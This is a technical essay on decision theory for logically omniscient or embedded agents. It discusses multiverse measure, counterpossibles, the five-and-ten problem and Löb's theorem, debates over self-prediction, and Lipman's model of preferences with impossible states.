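If measure is a mathematical fact, so is $q$, and no choice can change it. When $q$ is 0.5, for example, the weighted gain is $4 whether this person bets or refuses, so an impartial person has no reason to bet. A person who cares only about their own winnings does have a reason. If they bet, they have a 0.9 probability of being in a universe where the result is "a", so they can expect to gain $8. If they refuse, they gain nothing.

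A self-regarding person needs some such weighting. May quotes the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes, who asked in 1989 what betting would be like if every possible outcome occurred in some world. A bet at the longest odds would pay the most and be sure to win somewhere, but Hughes pointed out that the winnings could not be moved from one world to another. The bettor therefore needs to know how likely they are to be in the winning world, and measure is meant to supply this.

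Finney gave measure this role in his replies to Dai. He compared someone who refuses the bet because they care only about the universes where the result is "b" to a gambler in a single universe who cares only about what happens if an unlikely outcome occurs. He thought such a gambler might be rational in a sense but would do badly in practice. Dai answered that evolution would eliminate such gamblers in a single universe, but that in a multiverse they would survive and do well in the universes they care about.

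Finney replied that each of us is still more likely to encounter worlds with a high measure, because that is what measure means. In a simple case, running one simulated world nine times as often as another might make its inhabitants nine times as likely to experience that world. Dai said that the inhabitants would notice no difference, and it still wasn't clear why they should care nine times as much about the world run more often.

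Finney uses measure to determine where people should expect to be, which gives them a reason to act only if they care about where they are. Dai proposes that measure expresses how much a person cares about each universe. But if those weights don't depend on which universe the person is in, the weighted total is still the same whatever the person chooses. Neither account gives an impartial agent that knows all the logical facts a reason to prefer one option over another.

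Suppose an impartial agent lacks logical omniscience and doesn't know $q$, but thinks that 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely. If it bets, its act is evidence that betting is common among its instances, which raises the probability that $q$ is 0.9 to 0.9. The expected value of $q$ becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the weighted gain is about $6.56. If it refuses, the expected value of $q$ is 0.18 and the gain is about $1.44. The agent therefore has a reason to bet, although May would probably object that it is only pursuing good news. A logically omniscient agent already knows $q$, so its choice can't be evidence about it. Logical ignorance thus restores a choice on the first horn too, provided that the agent may treat its own act as evidence.

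### Preferences over the whole set of worlds

Finney also discussed whether belief in many worlds should ever change what a person does. Drawing on Dai's earlier posts, he described someone who chooses, before a coin toss, which fruit to receive for heads and which for tails. They slightly prefer apples to oranges, so if there is only one world, they should choose an apple for both results. If both results will occur in different branches, a person who values variety might choose an apple for heads and an orange for tails.

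For example, suppose an apple is worth 10, an orange is worth 9, and having different fruits in the two branches is worth an extra 1. An apple in both branches gives an average of 10, while one of each gives 9.5 plus the extra 1, or 10.5. Finney thought such cases arise only when preferences depend on relations between worlds. A person who only averaged the value of each world would always choose apples.

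His example works because the person chooses once, before the branches separate, and the choice determines what both branches contain. On the first horn, the choice varies between universes. There are four ways to assign the fruits to the results, and if all four are consistent with the person's definition, all four occur. The amount of variety in the multiverse is then fixed, so a love of variety gives the person no reason to choose one assignment over another.

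Pruss (2021) thinks that the quantum multiverse has the same problem. He argues that the whole of reality is the same whatever we do, and that preventing an evil only changes which branch one is in. This would destroy the part of ethics concerned with consequences and leave at most the part concerned with an agent's own conduct. Even that part might not survive intact, depending on what happens to personal identity when branches divide.

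Pruss and Finney disagree because they assume different things about how choices are distributed across branches. Pruss's argument works only if every option is taken in some branch, with weights that deliberation can't affect. In Finney's example, the person's deliberation is assumed to have the same result in both branches. If deliberation is mostly a reliable physical process, Finney's assumption is closer to the truth for most of the measure, and Pruss's conclusion is too strong. This reply isn't available on the first horn, because a logically omniscient agent already knows how much measure goes with each option.

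### What the agent has to value

In the exchange with May in January 2003, Dai argued that rationality should allow people to take other branches into account. He thought this view was more general, because anyone who optimises only within their own branch can be modelled as optimising across all branches with a special utility function.

On the first horn, this is false if the utility function depends only on what the multiverse contains, because any such function ranks the two outputs equally. To represent the preference of an agent that cares about its own universe, the function must also depend on which universe the agent is in.

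The first horn therefore needs an extra premise, that the agent's preferences depend only on what the multiverse contains and not on the agent's place in it. Dai accepted something close to this in December 2001, when he wrote that utility functions should be based on external reality, so that people choose actions for their overall effects on the multiverse. His reason was that people who valued only their own experiences would endlessly rerun simulations of their favourite ones. That is a reason to care about more than experience, but it doesn't show that people should care about every universe impartially, because someone could care only about the external reality of their own universe and still have no interest in rerunning simulations.

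By January 2003 Dai was undecided about a related question, convinced neither by people who optimise only within their own branch nor by people who count only the branches where they survive. If he still held his earlier view when he made his claim about logical omniscience in August 2002, the first horn applies to the kind of agent he had in mind, although such an agent faces a tie and could still pick either option. An agent that gives special weight to its own universe can be logically omniscient and still have a reason to choose, as long as it doesn't know which universe it is in.

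## Why knowing one's own choice removes the alternatives

The second half of the dilemma arises even without a multiverse. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent in a single universe should know its own action if it knows its own code and follows standard probability theory. To choose well, though, it still has to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

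### Conditioning on an act that won't happen

When the fixed program that outputs 1 averaged over the situations in which it outputs 2, the result was 0/0. The fault might lie with the formula, which defines the probability of $B$ given $A$ as a ratio:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

Hájek rejects this definition in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He argues that the probability of a statement given itself should be 1, even if the statement has no probability of its own and so the ratio has no value. Some theories treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it. This helps with events that have zero probability but could still happen. A dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing on any exact point, but if we learn that it landed on one of two points, it makes sense to give each a probability of one half.

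Output 2 is different because it is a contradiction for the fixed program. Under Karl Popper's axioms for basic conditional probabilities, every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction, so output 2 would certainly bring 4 units of value and would also certainly bring 400. The program now has conflicting values for output 2 instead of no value.

An agent can still misjudge its alternatives even if, as is commonly suggested, the possibility of hardware failure keeps it from being certain what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 6 and the right path 10, but the damage would lower the agent's payoff by 8 in other ways. Given that it goes right, the agent expects 10 − 8 = 2, so it goes left. This calculation is also why it expects to go left.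 Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a similar agent, which would pay to have itself reset if it learned that it was taking the best action, because only damage could explain its doing so.

In the earlier example, a one-in-a-billion chance of output 2 was enough because every description containing output 2 was worth 4. That assumption fails in the cosmic ray example. A little uncertainty gives the untaken act a value, but that value may depend more on what would cause the agent to take the act than on what the act would cause. This is why Demski and Garrabrant say that rejecting logical omniscience doesn't solve the problem.

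### Conditionals that begin with an impossibility

The program could also check, without using probabilities, whether a sentence such as "if I output 2, there will be 4 units of value" is true. On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard account of "if it were" sentences, such a sentence is true if its "then" part holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which its "if" part holds. If no possible world fits the "if" part, the sentence is called a counterpossible and is automatically true. It is then true that if the fixed program output 2, there would be 4 units of value, and also true that there would be 400, so the program cannot use these sentences to compare output 2 with output 1.

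A simpler reading leads to the same conclusion. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a deliberating person can take "if I do p, q will result" to mean "either not-p or q". Ramsey added that p is something the person has the power to make true or false. An agent that already knows not-p also knows that "either not-p or q" is true, whatever q is.

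Many people find this hard to accept, because some counterpossibles seem informative. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts think the claim is false, but if it were true, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That conditional would still seem right if someone proved tomorrow that P is not equal to NP. But assuming P = NP would then contradict the proof, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so "the cryptography would fail" and "the cryptography would be fine" would follow equally well.

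In 1997 the philosopher Daniel Nolan defended the view that some counterpossibles are false. He added impossible worlds to the possible ones and kept the test of similarity. In one of his examples, Thomas Hobbes tries to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass, which is impossible. It seems false that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Timothy Williamson has defended the standard account against such examples. He thinks people judge these sentences false because they rely on a rule of thumb that "if A, then C" and "if A, then not C" can't both be right. The rule works for ordinary conditionals but fails when A is impossible.

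If Nolan is right, the fixed program can rank its options, provided that the most similar impossible world in which it outputs 2 contains 4 units of value. That is far from clear. The program outputs 1 because output 1 brings 10, output 2 brings 4, 10 is larger than 4, and its rule is to return the output that brings more. If it outputs 2, at least one of these must be wrong. If the rule failed, output 2 still brings 4. But if the program kept to its rule and the arithmetic is sound, output 2 must bring more than 10, and the program seems to have a reason to choose it. An agent that trusts its own judgment will naturally reason in this second way and so overrate every option it knows it won't take.

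Nolan's view allows for a right answer but doesn't provide one. Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic would break if a deterministic program output something other than what it does, and what else would change as a result. They had no theory that answered this, and they weren't sure the question had an answer.

### The five-and-ten problem

A cautious program might rely only on conditionals that it can prove. Even this can go badly wrong in about the easiest decision there is. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant write the situation as two short programs. The universe program returns 10 if the agent takes the $10 and 5 if it takes the $5. The agent, which knows both programs, searches for a proof of some statement of the form

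"If I take the $5, I get $x$, and if I take the $10, I get $y$",

where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find none and take the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0". The agent can reason about $P$ as follows.

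1. If $P$ has a proof, I will find a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, and I will take the $5.
2. I will then get 5, so the first half of $P$ will be true. I won't take the $10, so the second half will be true too, because its "if" part will be false.
3. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.

So far this is only hypothetical, since nobody has shown that $P$ is provable. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that fills the gap. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable". For any system of axioms that includes enough arithmetic,

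$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then it proves } P.$$

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". Suppose that $L$ is provable. Then "if $L$ is provable, then $P$" is also provable. So is "$L$ is provable", because checking a proof is a routine calculation the system can do. Together, these two statements give a proof of $P$, and by assumption, $P$ is true if it is provable. So if $L$ is provable, then $P$, which is equivalent to $L$. The system has therefore proved $L$. It can then prove that $L$ is provable, and $P$ follows.

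The agent's third step is the assumption that Löb's theorem needs, so $P$ is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5. It has made no mistake in logic, and everything it proved is true. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't help, because taking the $5 keeps the conclusion true.

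*Issue with the 5 10 problem*, a forum post, objects to the first step. The writer doubts that the agent can prove that it would act on a proof of $P$, and suspects that the argument confuses the existence of a proof with the agent's finding one in its search. The distinction matters if the agent gives up after a fixed number of steps, because the argument must then be about proofs short enough for the search to reach. It also needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which is why the search must be long. But the distinction makes no difference for a logically omniscient agent, which already knows everything that is provable.

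Demski and Garrabrant concede that their agent is biased, since it takes the $10 only when it finds no proof in favour of the $5. A fairer agent would search for any proof of what both acts pay, starting with the shortest, and then take the better act. Here it would take the $10, because the universe program is so simple that the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, so if the universe program is rewritten to do the same thing in a roundabout way, the genuine proof becomes longer and the agent may find a spurious one first.

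Suppose instead that the biased agent could consult every true statement of this form, not just the provable ones. If it takes the $10, it gets 10, so $y$ can only be 10. No value of $x$ is larger, so the agent has no reason to take the $5. If it takes the $5, then $P$ is true and the agent has a reason to do so. Either act is consistent with its rule, although taking the $10 brings twice as much money. The agent's conditionals are true because of what it does, so they can't help it decide what to do.

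### Acting against the proof

One remedy is to have the agent check, before comparing its options, whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it can, it takes that option. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* calls this the chicken rule and treats it as the proof-searching agent's equivalent of occasionally trying every option at random. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent can avoid spurious proofs only if it is willing to defy a proof that it will take a certain action.

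Suppose the contrary agent could prove that it gets 0 if it takes the $10. It can easily prove from the universe program that it gets 10 if it takes the $10. It can't get both, so it could prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and its axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms prove only truths, the agent can't prove that it gets 0 for taking the $10, and it never has to defy a proof. It is left with the conditionals that give the correct payoffs, and it takes the $10.

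Soares and Fallenstein discuss a method that has the same effect without a separate rule. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act for which it can prove "if I do this, I get that outcome". If it could prove that it won't take some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, because any conditional with a false "if" part is true. It would then take that act, or another act it could prove leads to the best outcome. They credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing that the method therefore works when an agent applies it to itself.

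The method can fail when someone applies it to another program. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low bring 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. The program provably never returns Med, so there is a proof that it gets 3 if it returns Med. A search that tries Med before High will name Med as the program's best act. The method avoids this error only for an agent whose behaviour depends on the proofs it finds.

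The contrary rule can't help the omniscient agent on the second horn. That agent's definition entails that it won't take one of its options. Because the agent is omniscient, it knows this, and the rule then makes it take that option, which is a contradiction. So no agent can follow the rule while having a definition that settles its act and knowing everything that follows from that definition. Dai's 2006 argument that agents can't deduce their own decisions relied on the same kind of contradiction.

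An ordinary program avoids the contradiction because its search for proofs ends. Its output follows from its code, and writing out every step of the run would prove this. But that proof would include the whole unsuccessful search, so it is too long for the search to find. The limit on the search keeps the program from knowing its own output, and an omniscient agent has no such limit.

There is one way for an agent with no limit to follow the rule. It must know everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic but nothing stronger, and apply the rule to proofs from those axioms. If the axioms prove only truths, then for any option, they can't prove that the agent won't take it, so there is no contradiction. But each option is then consistent with what the agent knows. If being free of contradiction is enough for something to exist, as in Tegmark's 1998 paper, there is a universe for each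 option, and the agent faces the first horn of the dilemma again.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its choice

Philosophers had been arguing about self-prediction for decades without mentioning programs. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes the central question as whether people can treat an action as open to them and also assign a probability to taking it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi say they can't, while James Joyce and Hájek say they can.

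Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) separates a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, deliberators must regard each of their options as a serious possibility, so nothing they fully believe may rule one out. On the strong thesis, they should not assign probabilities to their options. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, states the weak thesis differently, as a ban on giving an option a probability of 0 or 1. Levi objects that some things with zero probability are still possible. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, there is zero probability that the share of heads will fail to settle at one half, but it is logically possible.

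Levi argues for the strong thesis using a bet. Suppose a diner who prefers red wine to white is about to order, and someone offers a bet that pays $10 if the diner orders red. At any price below $10, the diner can profit by buying the bet and ordering red. If the price people will pay for a bet measures how probable they think the outcome is, the diner must be certain of ordering red. By the weak thesis, white is then not an option. The same reasoning applies to any inferior option, so there would never be any for principles of rational choice to exclude.

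Rabinowicz concludes instead that a person's willingness to bet is a poor measure of probability when the person controls the result. The diner may still think it 70% likely that they will order red. Levi accepts that people can coherently have such probabilities, but says these probabilities are useless for deciding what to do.

In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) derives the strong thesis from a more general principle. A person's reasons for choosing an option may mention the option, but they may not depend on the fact that the person chooses it, unless the aim is to show someone else that choice. In Gaifman's main example, Adam can take one box for $10 or two boxes for $20, and a trustworthy Mr Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking only one box to earn the bonus would be rational, so it wouldn't earn the bonus. If Adam then concludes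 that taking two boxes must be irrational and takes them for the bonus, that choice would be rational too, and he again wouldn't earn it. Gaifman's solution is that Adam has to leave the bonus out of his deliberation and take the $20. For the same reason, people have to leave forecasts of their own choices out of their deliberation.

According to Gaifman, an ordinary agent loses nothing by leaving the forecast of its own acts out of the calculation, because the probabilities of those acts cancel as long as they are positive, as they did for the ignorant program. The omniscient agent can't simply leave its forecast out, because some of its acts have probability zero.

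Hájek thinks the strong thesis has strange consequences. People who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. Someone who this morning gave a probability of one half to choosing red wine would have to lose that probability when they started to deliberate and recover it afterwards, without learning anything either time. The ban also extends to events linked to the choice. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the ban prevents him from assigning a probability to her worrying.

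These are good reasons to doubt the strong thesis, but the second horn depends only on the weak one. Hájek's deliberators don't know what they will do, whereas the omniscient agent does. Gaifman himself describes a case that seems to challenge the weak thesis more. A person has settled their preferences and estimates and only has to finish a slow calculation. A friend who is quicker at arithmetic says "I know you'll choose A", and the person chooses A without finishing. Gaifman finds nothing incoherent in this. On his account, the person had already chosen to take whichever option the calculation favoured, and used the friend as a calculator.

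The friend had to work out the value of both options before she could say which was better, and she could do so because she didn't yet know the answer. An omniscient agent differs from her in more than speed, because it never goes through this stage. It knows which option it takes as soon as it knows anything, but it still needs a value for the other one.

In a passage that Liu and Price quote, Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may "legitimately ignore any evidence she might possess about what she is likely to do". Liu and Price argue that his disagreement with Levi is mostly about words. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't, but neither accepts a prediction of an act as a reason for doing it.

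Joyce's principle is plausible for ordinary evidence. A woman who has ordered red wine on every previous visit can set that record aside, because she can still order white and prove wrong any forecast based on it. The omniscient agent has a proof of what it will choose, and nothing it does could prove that wrong. To set the proof aside, it would also have to ignore some of its own code or some step of reasoning, since otherwise it would derive its output again. It would then be deliberating as though it were not logically omniscient, which is what Dai says it must do.

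### Treating the act as an intervention

Causal decision theorists can reply that the trouble comes from asking what an act would indicate. They ask what it would cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,u(A, K)$$

Each $K$ is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. The formula uses the unconditional probability of $K$, so it never divides by the probability of the act. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent is certain of one hypothesis, that taking the $10 brings 10 and taking the $5 brings 5, so it should take the $10 even if it is sure that it won't. For the fixed program, output 1 scores 10 and output 2 scores 4. The formula therefore seems to avoid the second horn of the dilemma.

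But the hypothesis assumes that output 2 would bring 4, and for the fixed program that claim is a counterpossible. One way to justify it is computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, as Soares and Fallenstein present it. The agent draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, where one of the points is its own act. It then cuts the arrows leading into the act, sets the act to whatever it wants to test, and follows the remaining arrows to see what changes.

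If natural causes alone determine the act, the altered description is strange but consistent, because the laws of nature could have been different or a wire could have failed. Fusco (2023), who defends causal decision theory against an objection by Adam Elga, notes that laws serve as predictors of what an agent does. An act that breaks a law is then like an act that proves a predictor wrong, which people can imagine without contradiction. But it is a contradiction for a program to run correctly and give an output other than the one its code entails.

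The difference matters when the same program runs in two places. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Pearl's method changes one agent's act without changing $p$, the probability that the other agent cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein prefer to change the program's output, which changes both agents' acts together.

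| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Change one agent's act | $2p$ | $2p + 1$ |
| Change the program's output | 2 | 1 |

The first method recommends defecting and the second recommends cooperating. If neither agent malfunctions, both methods describe something impossible. In the first, one program gives two different outputs, and in the second, a program gives an output that its code rules out. Logic doesn't settle which impossibility the agent should use, and many decision theorists defend the first method. The second method also lacks a general rule for what else should change along with the program's output. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, and other agents that only reason similarly to it.

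The all-universes hypothesis makes the causal reply harder to use. If a wire could fail and change the program's output from 1 to 2, then a universe where this happens is consistent, so it already exists. This is the first horn of the dilemma again, and an agent that cares about the total across all universes faces a tie between its options.

To break the tie, the causal theorist has to alter the act and hold all the other universes fixed, as Hill does. If no wire can fail, the altered multiverse contains an inconsistent universe in which the fixed program outputs 2. If wires can fail, the altered multiverse is missing a universe that logic requires. We can assign either multiverse a value in the causal formula, but the agent can't calculate that value from the logical facts it knows until someone decides which of those facts it should give up.

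## Lipman's model: deriving impossible states from preferences

Dai's remedy needs an agent that has missed some consequences of what it knows, and a decision theory that still works for such an agent. Lipman gives three reasons against the obvious way to build such a theory, which is to keep Savage's theory and add impossible states to its list of states.

One problem is that the model gives a poor reasoner a far bigger task than a perfect one, because Savage's agent has to rank every possible act. Suppose that the agent in the square-root example can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks that each could be anything from 0 to 9. Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, ten for each digit, although only one state is possible. An act would be a single sum of money if there were only one state, but with 100,000 states it is a list of 100,000 sums, and the agent must rank all such lists.

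Lipman next objects that the modeller has no guide to which impossible states to include. Suppose a box contains $200x$ dollars, where $x$ is 1, and the agent understands multiplication but doesn't realise that the box holds $200. The model then needs a state in which multiplication works as usual but 200 times 1 is not 200. If the modeller includes that state, it is hard to see which others to exclude.

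Lipman thinks the objection about learning may matter most. Savage's theory relies on what the agent would prefer if it learned that some event had occurred. If envelope $a$ held $10 more than envelope $b$, $b$ held $10 more than envelope $c$, and $c$ held $10 more than $a$, then $a$ would hold $30 more than itself. Nobody can be expected to have sensible preferences after learning that.

Lipman's solution is to keep impossible states out of the choice problem and put them in the theorist's representation of the agent's preferences. Savage treated probabilities and utilities the same way, inferring them from the agent's choices. Lipman starts with the possible states and ordinary acts, looks at how the agent's preferences vary with what it hears, and adds the impossible states needed to explain the variation. The agent's preferences therefore determine which impossible states the model needs,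 and the method doesn't require the agent to rank extra acts or to have preferences after hearing a contradiction. Philosophers had proposed many logics for imperfect reasoners, and none was obviously the right one. Lipman (1993) says in *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents* that his approach gives the agent's logic the same basis as its utility function.

The approach also avoids a regress. Many models of limited reasoning assume that the agent handles its limits optimally, which may be a harder problem than the original one. If impossible states only describe the agent's preferences, the model doesn't need to explain how the agent thinks about them. But for the same reason, the model gives the agent no advice. Dai wanted a theory for an agent that is still working out what to do, and Lipman's model doesn't provide one, because an observer derives the impossible states from preferences the agent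 already has.

### Statements, states and preferences

Suppose that a card bears either the number 8,051 or a prime number, and consider three statements about it:

- $a$: the number is 8,051
- $b$: the number is 83 × 97
- $c$: the number is prime

Since 83 × 97 = 8,051, statements $a$ and $b$ are equivalent, and $c$ contradicts both. The agent can multiply but can't factor, so it infers $a$ when it hears $b$ but doesn't infer $b$ when it hears $a$.

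Lipman's model begins with a set of statements, $\Phi$, and a list of the consistent collections of those statements. Each consistent collection is an information set, something the agent might hear. For the card, the information sets are $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{c\}$ and the empty set $\varnothing$ (hearing nothing). A possible state is an information set that becomes inconsistent if any other statement is added. The statements in it are true there and all others are false. The card has two possible states, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$.

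Let $S$ be the set of possible states, which Lipman assumes to be finite, and let $S(I)$ be the set of possible states in which everything in the information set $I$ is true. Two information sets $I$ and $J$ are logically equivalent if $S(I) = S(J)$. Both $S(\{a\})$ and $S(\{b\})$ contain only $\{a,b\}$, so $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are logically equivalent.

As in Savage's theory, an act assigns a sum of money to each possible state. The agent chooses between a sure $100 and a box that pays $200 if the number is not prime and nothing if it is. The box therefore pays 200 in $\{a,b\}$ and 0 in $\{c\}$.

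Lipman starts with a separate ranking $\succsim_I$ of acts for each information set $I$. This is the agent's final ranking, once it has heard $I$ and done all the thinking it is going to do. Savage's agent has a single ranking, from which the theorist derives how the agent would rank acts after learning something. Lipman's agent doesn't have to know in advance how it would respond to each piece of information.

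In ordinary expected utility theory, an agent that hears $I$ discards the possible states in which $I$ is false. It discards the same state whether it hears $a$ or $b$, so its ranking must be the same in both cases. Lipman locates the assumption of logical omniscience in this step, not in the use of probabilities or the rule for updating them. The card agent doesn't fit this theory, because it takes the $100 if it hears $a$ and the box if it hears $b$.

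### From recognised equivalences to impossible states

Lipman's next step is to find the equivalences that the agent does see. Two information sets are a recognised equivalence, written $I \approx I'$, if they are logically equivalent and the agent ranks acts the same way after hearing either:

$$I \approx I' \iff S(I) = S(I') \text{ and } \succsim_I \; = \; \succsim_{I'}$$

For the card agent, $\{b\} \approx \{a,b\}$, because once it has heard $b$ it works out $a$ for itself, so hearing $a$ as well changes nothing. But the agent does not recognise $\{a\}$ as equivalent to $\{b\}$ or to $\{a,b\}$.

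These equivalences give an ordering of information sets by how much they convey to the agent:

$$I \geq^* I' \iff I \approx I' \text{ or } I \approx I \cup I'$$

The second condition means that adding $I'$ to $I$ makes no difference, because the agent already had $I'$. So $\{b\} \geq^* \{a\}$, but not $\{a\} \geq^* \{b\}$.

An extended state set, $S^*$, contains all the possible states and any other collections of statements that the theorist needs. $S^*(I)$ is the set of members of $S^*$ in which everything in $I$ is true. Lipman requires two information sets to leave the same extended states exactly when the agent treats them as the same: $S^*(I) = S^*(I')$ if and only if $I \approx I'$. He says that an $S^*$ meeting this condition preserves the recognised equivalences.

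For the card agent, it is enough to add the impossible state $\{a\}$, in which the number is 8,051 but is neither 83 × 97 nor prime.

| What the agent hears | Possible states left | Extended states left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\{a,b\}$, $\{c\}$ | $\{a,b\}$, $\{c\}$, $\{a\}$ |
| $a$ | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a,b\}$, $\{a\}$ |
| $b$ | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ |
| $c$ | $\{c\}$ | $\{c\}$ |

Theorem 1 confirms that the ordering does what it should. An extended state set preserves the recognised equivalences if and only if, for all information sets $I$ and $I'$,

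$$I \geq^* I' \iff S^*(I) \subseteq S^*(I')$$

Information that conveys more to the agent narrows the agent's extended states further. The theorist can therefore read some facts about the states from the preferences. Since $\{b\} \geq^* \{a\}$, for instance, $a$ must be true in every extended state where $b$ is true.

Theorem 2 states when a suitable $S^*$ exists. It exists if and only if the agent's preferences are "consistent", which here has nothing to do with contradictions. It means that the ordering meets two conditions:

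1. If $I \geq^* I'$ and $I' \geq^* I''$, then $I \geq^* I''$.
2. $I \geq^* I'$ exactly when $I \geq^* \{\varphi\}$ for every statement $\varphi$ in $I'$.

Both conditions follow from Theorem 1, which ties the ordering to the way sets of states contain one another. If one set lies inside a second and the second lies inside a third, then the first lies inside the third, which gives the first condition. The second condition holds because the states in which all of $I'$ is true are those shared by the sets for its separate statements:

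$$S^*(I') = \bigcap_{\varphi \in I'} S^*(\{\varphi\})$$

A set that lies inside each $S^*(\{\varphi\})$ therefore also lies inside $S^*(I')$. If an agent's ordering violated either condition, no set of states could match it, however bizarre the states.

To prove the other direction, Lipman constructs the states. For each $I$, he combines all the information sets that the agent recognises as equivalent to $I$ and makes the result a state. For the card agent this produces $\{a,b\}$, $\{c\}$, $\{a\}$ and $\varnothing$, a state in which none of the three statements is true. The construction works whenever the two conditions hold, but it can include unnecessary states, such as $\varnothing$ here.

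### Expected utility with impossible states

An act assigns payoffs only to possible states, so the theorist has to decide what each act pays in the impossible ones. Lipman does this with a function $h$, which turns each act $f$ into an extended act $h(f)$ that pays the same as $f$ in every possible state. The preferences have an extended expected utility representation if there are an $S^*$ that preserves the recognised equivalences, a function $h$, a utility function $u$ and a probability distribution $\mu$ on $S^*$ such that

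$$f \succsim_I g \iff E_\mu\big[u(h(f)(s^*)) \mid s^* \in S^*(I)\big] \geq E_\mu\big[u(h(g)(s^*)) \mid s^* \in S^*(I)\big]$$

This must hold for every information set $I$ after which the agent is not indifferent between all acts. For each such set, the possible states in $S(I)$ must also have positive total probability. Without this requirement, as Lipman notes, the representation would be almost trivial, because the theorist could put all the probability on impossible states.

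Suppose that the card agent's utility is proportional to money and that $\{a,b\}$, $\{c\}$ and $\{a\}$ have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Suppose the agent also treats $\{a\}$ like $\{c\}$, so the box pays nothing in $\{a\}$. The sure option pays $100 in all three states.

If the agent hears $b$, only $\{a,b\}$ is left. The box is worth 200, and the agent takes it. If it hears $a$, both $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a\}$ are left, and the value of the box is

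$$\frac{\tfrac14 \times 200 + \tfrac12 \times 0}{\tfrac14 + \tfrac12} = \frac{50}{0.75} \approx 66.7$$

so it takes the $100. If it hears nothing, the box is worth 50.

An agent that has heard $a$ changes its mind and takes the box when it then hears $b$, although a logically omniscient agent would already have inferred $b$ from $a$. Nothing the agent could hear would convince it that it is in $\{a\}$, because no information set leaves $\{a\}$ as the only state. The impossible state affects the agent's choices only by reducing the weight on the possible one.

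Theorem 3 gives conditions for the representation to exist. Two are necessary. The preferences must be consistent in the sense of Theorem 2, and after each piece of information some utility function must rank the acts as the agent does. These are sufficient if at least one of two further conditions also holds, though neither of these is necessary:

- $\Phi$ contains a contradiction, meaning a statement that is false in every possible state.
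- Whenever the agent hears something that it recognises as equivalent to a single possible state, it ranks acts by what they pay in that state, using one utility function that takes every real value.

The card agent satisfies the second of these, because after hearing $b$ it cares only about an act's payoffs in $\{a,b\}$, and after hearing $c$ it cares only about the act's payoff in $\{c\}$.

Savage suspected that dropping logical omniscience would lead to paradox. Theorem 3 shows that it need not, at least for an observer describing an agent with finitely many possible states. The agent has a definite ranking after everything it might hear, and the representation is consistent even though some of its states are contradictory.

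### Agents that make fewer mistakes

The model allows any pattern of recognised equivalences that meets the two conditions, so the impossible states can be very strange. Lipman's next two theorems show how much less strange they become if the agent reasons better. Both assume that $\Phi$ contains no contradictions, although he explains how to adapt them if it contains some.

Theorem 4 concerns an agent that recognizes everything that follows from any single statement. If $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ in ordinary logic, then $\{\varphi\} \geq^* \{\psi\}$ for this agent. Its preferences have this property if and only if the theorist can build all its extended states from possible states by taking what some of them have in common and then merging the results.

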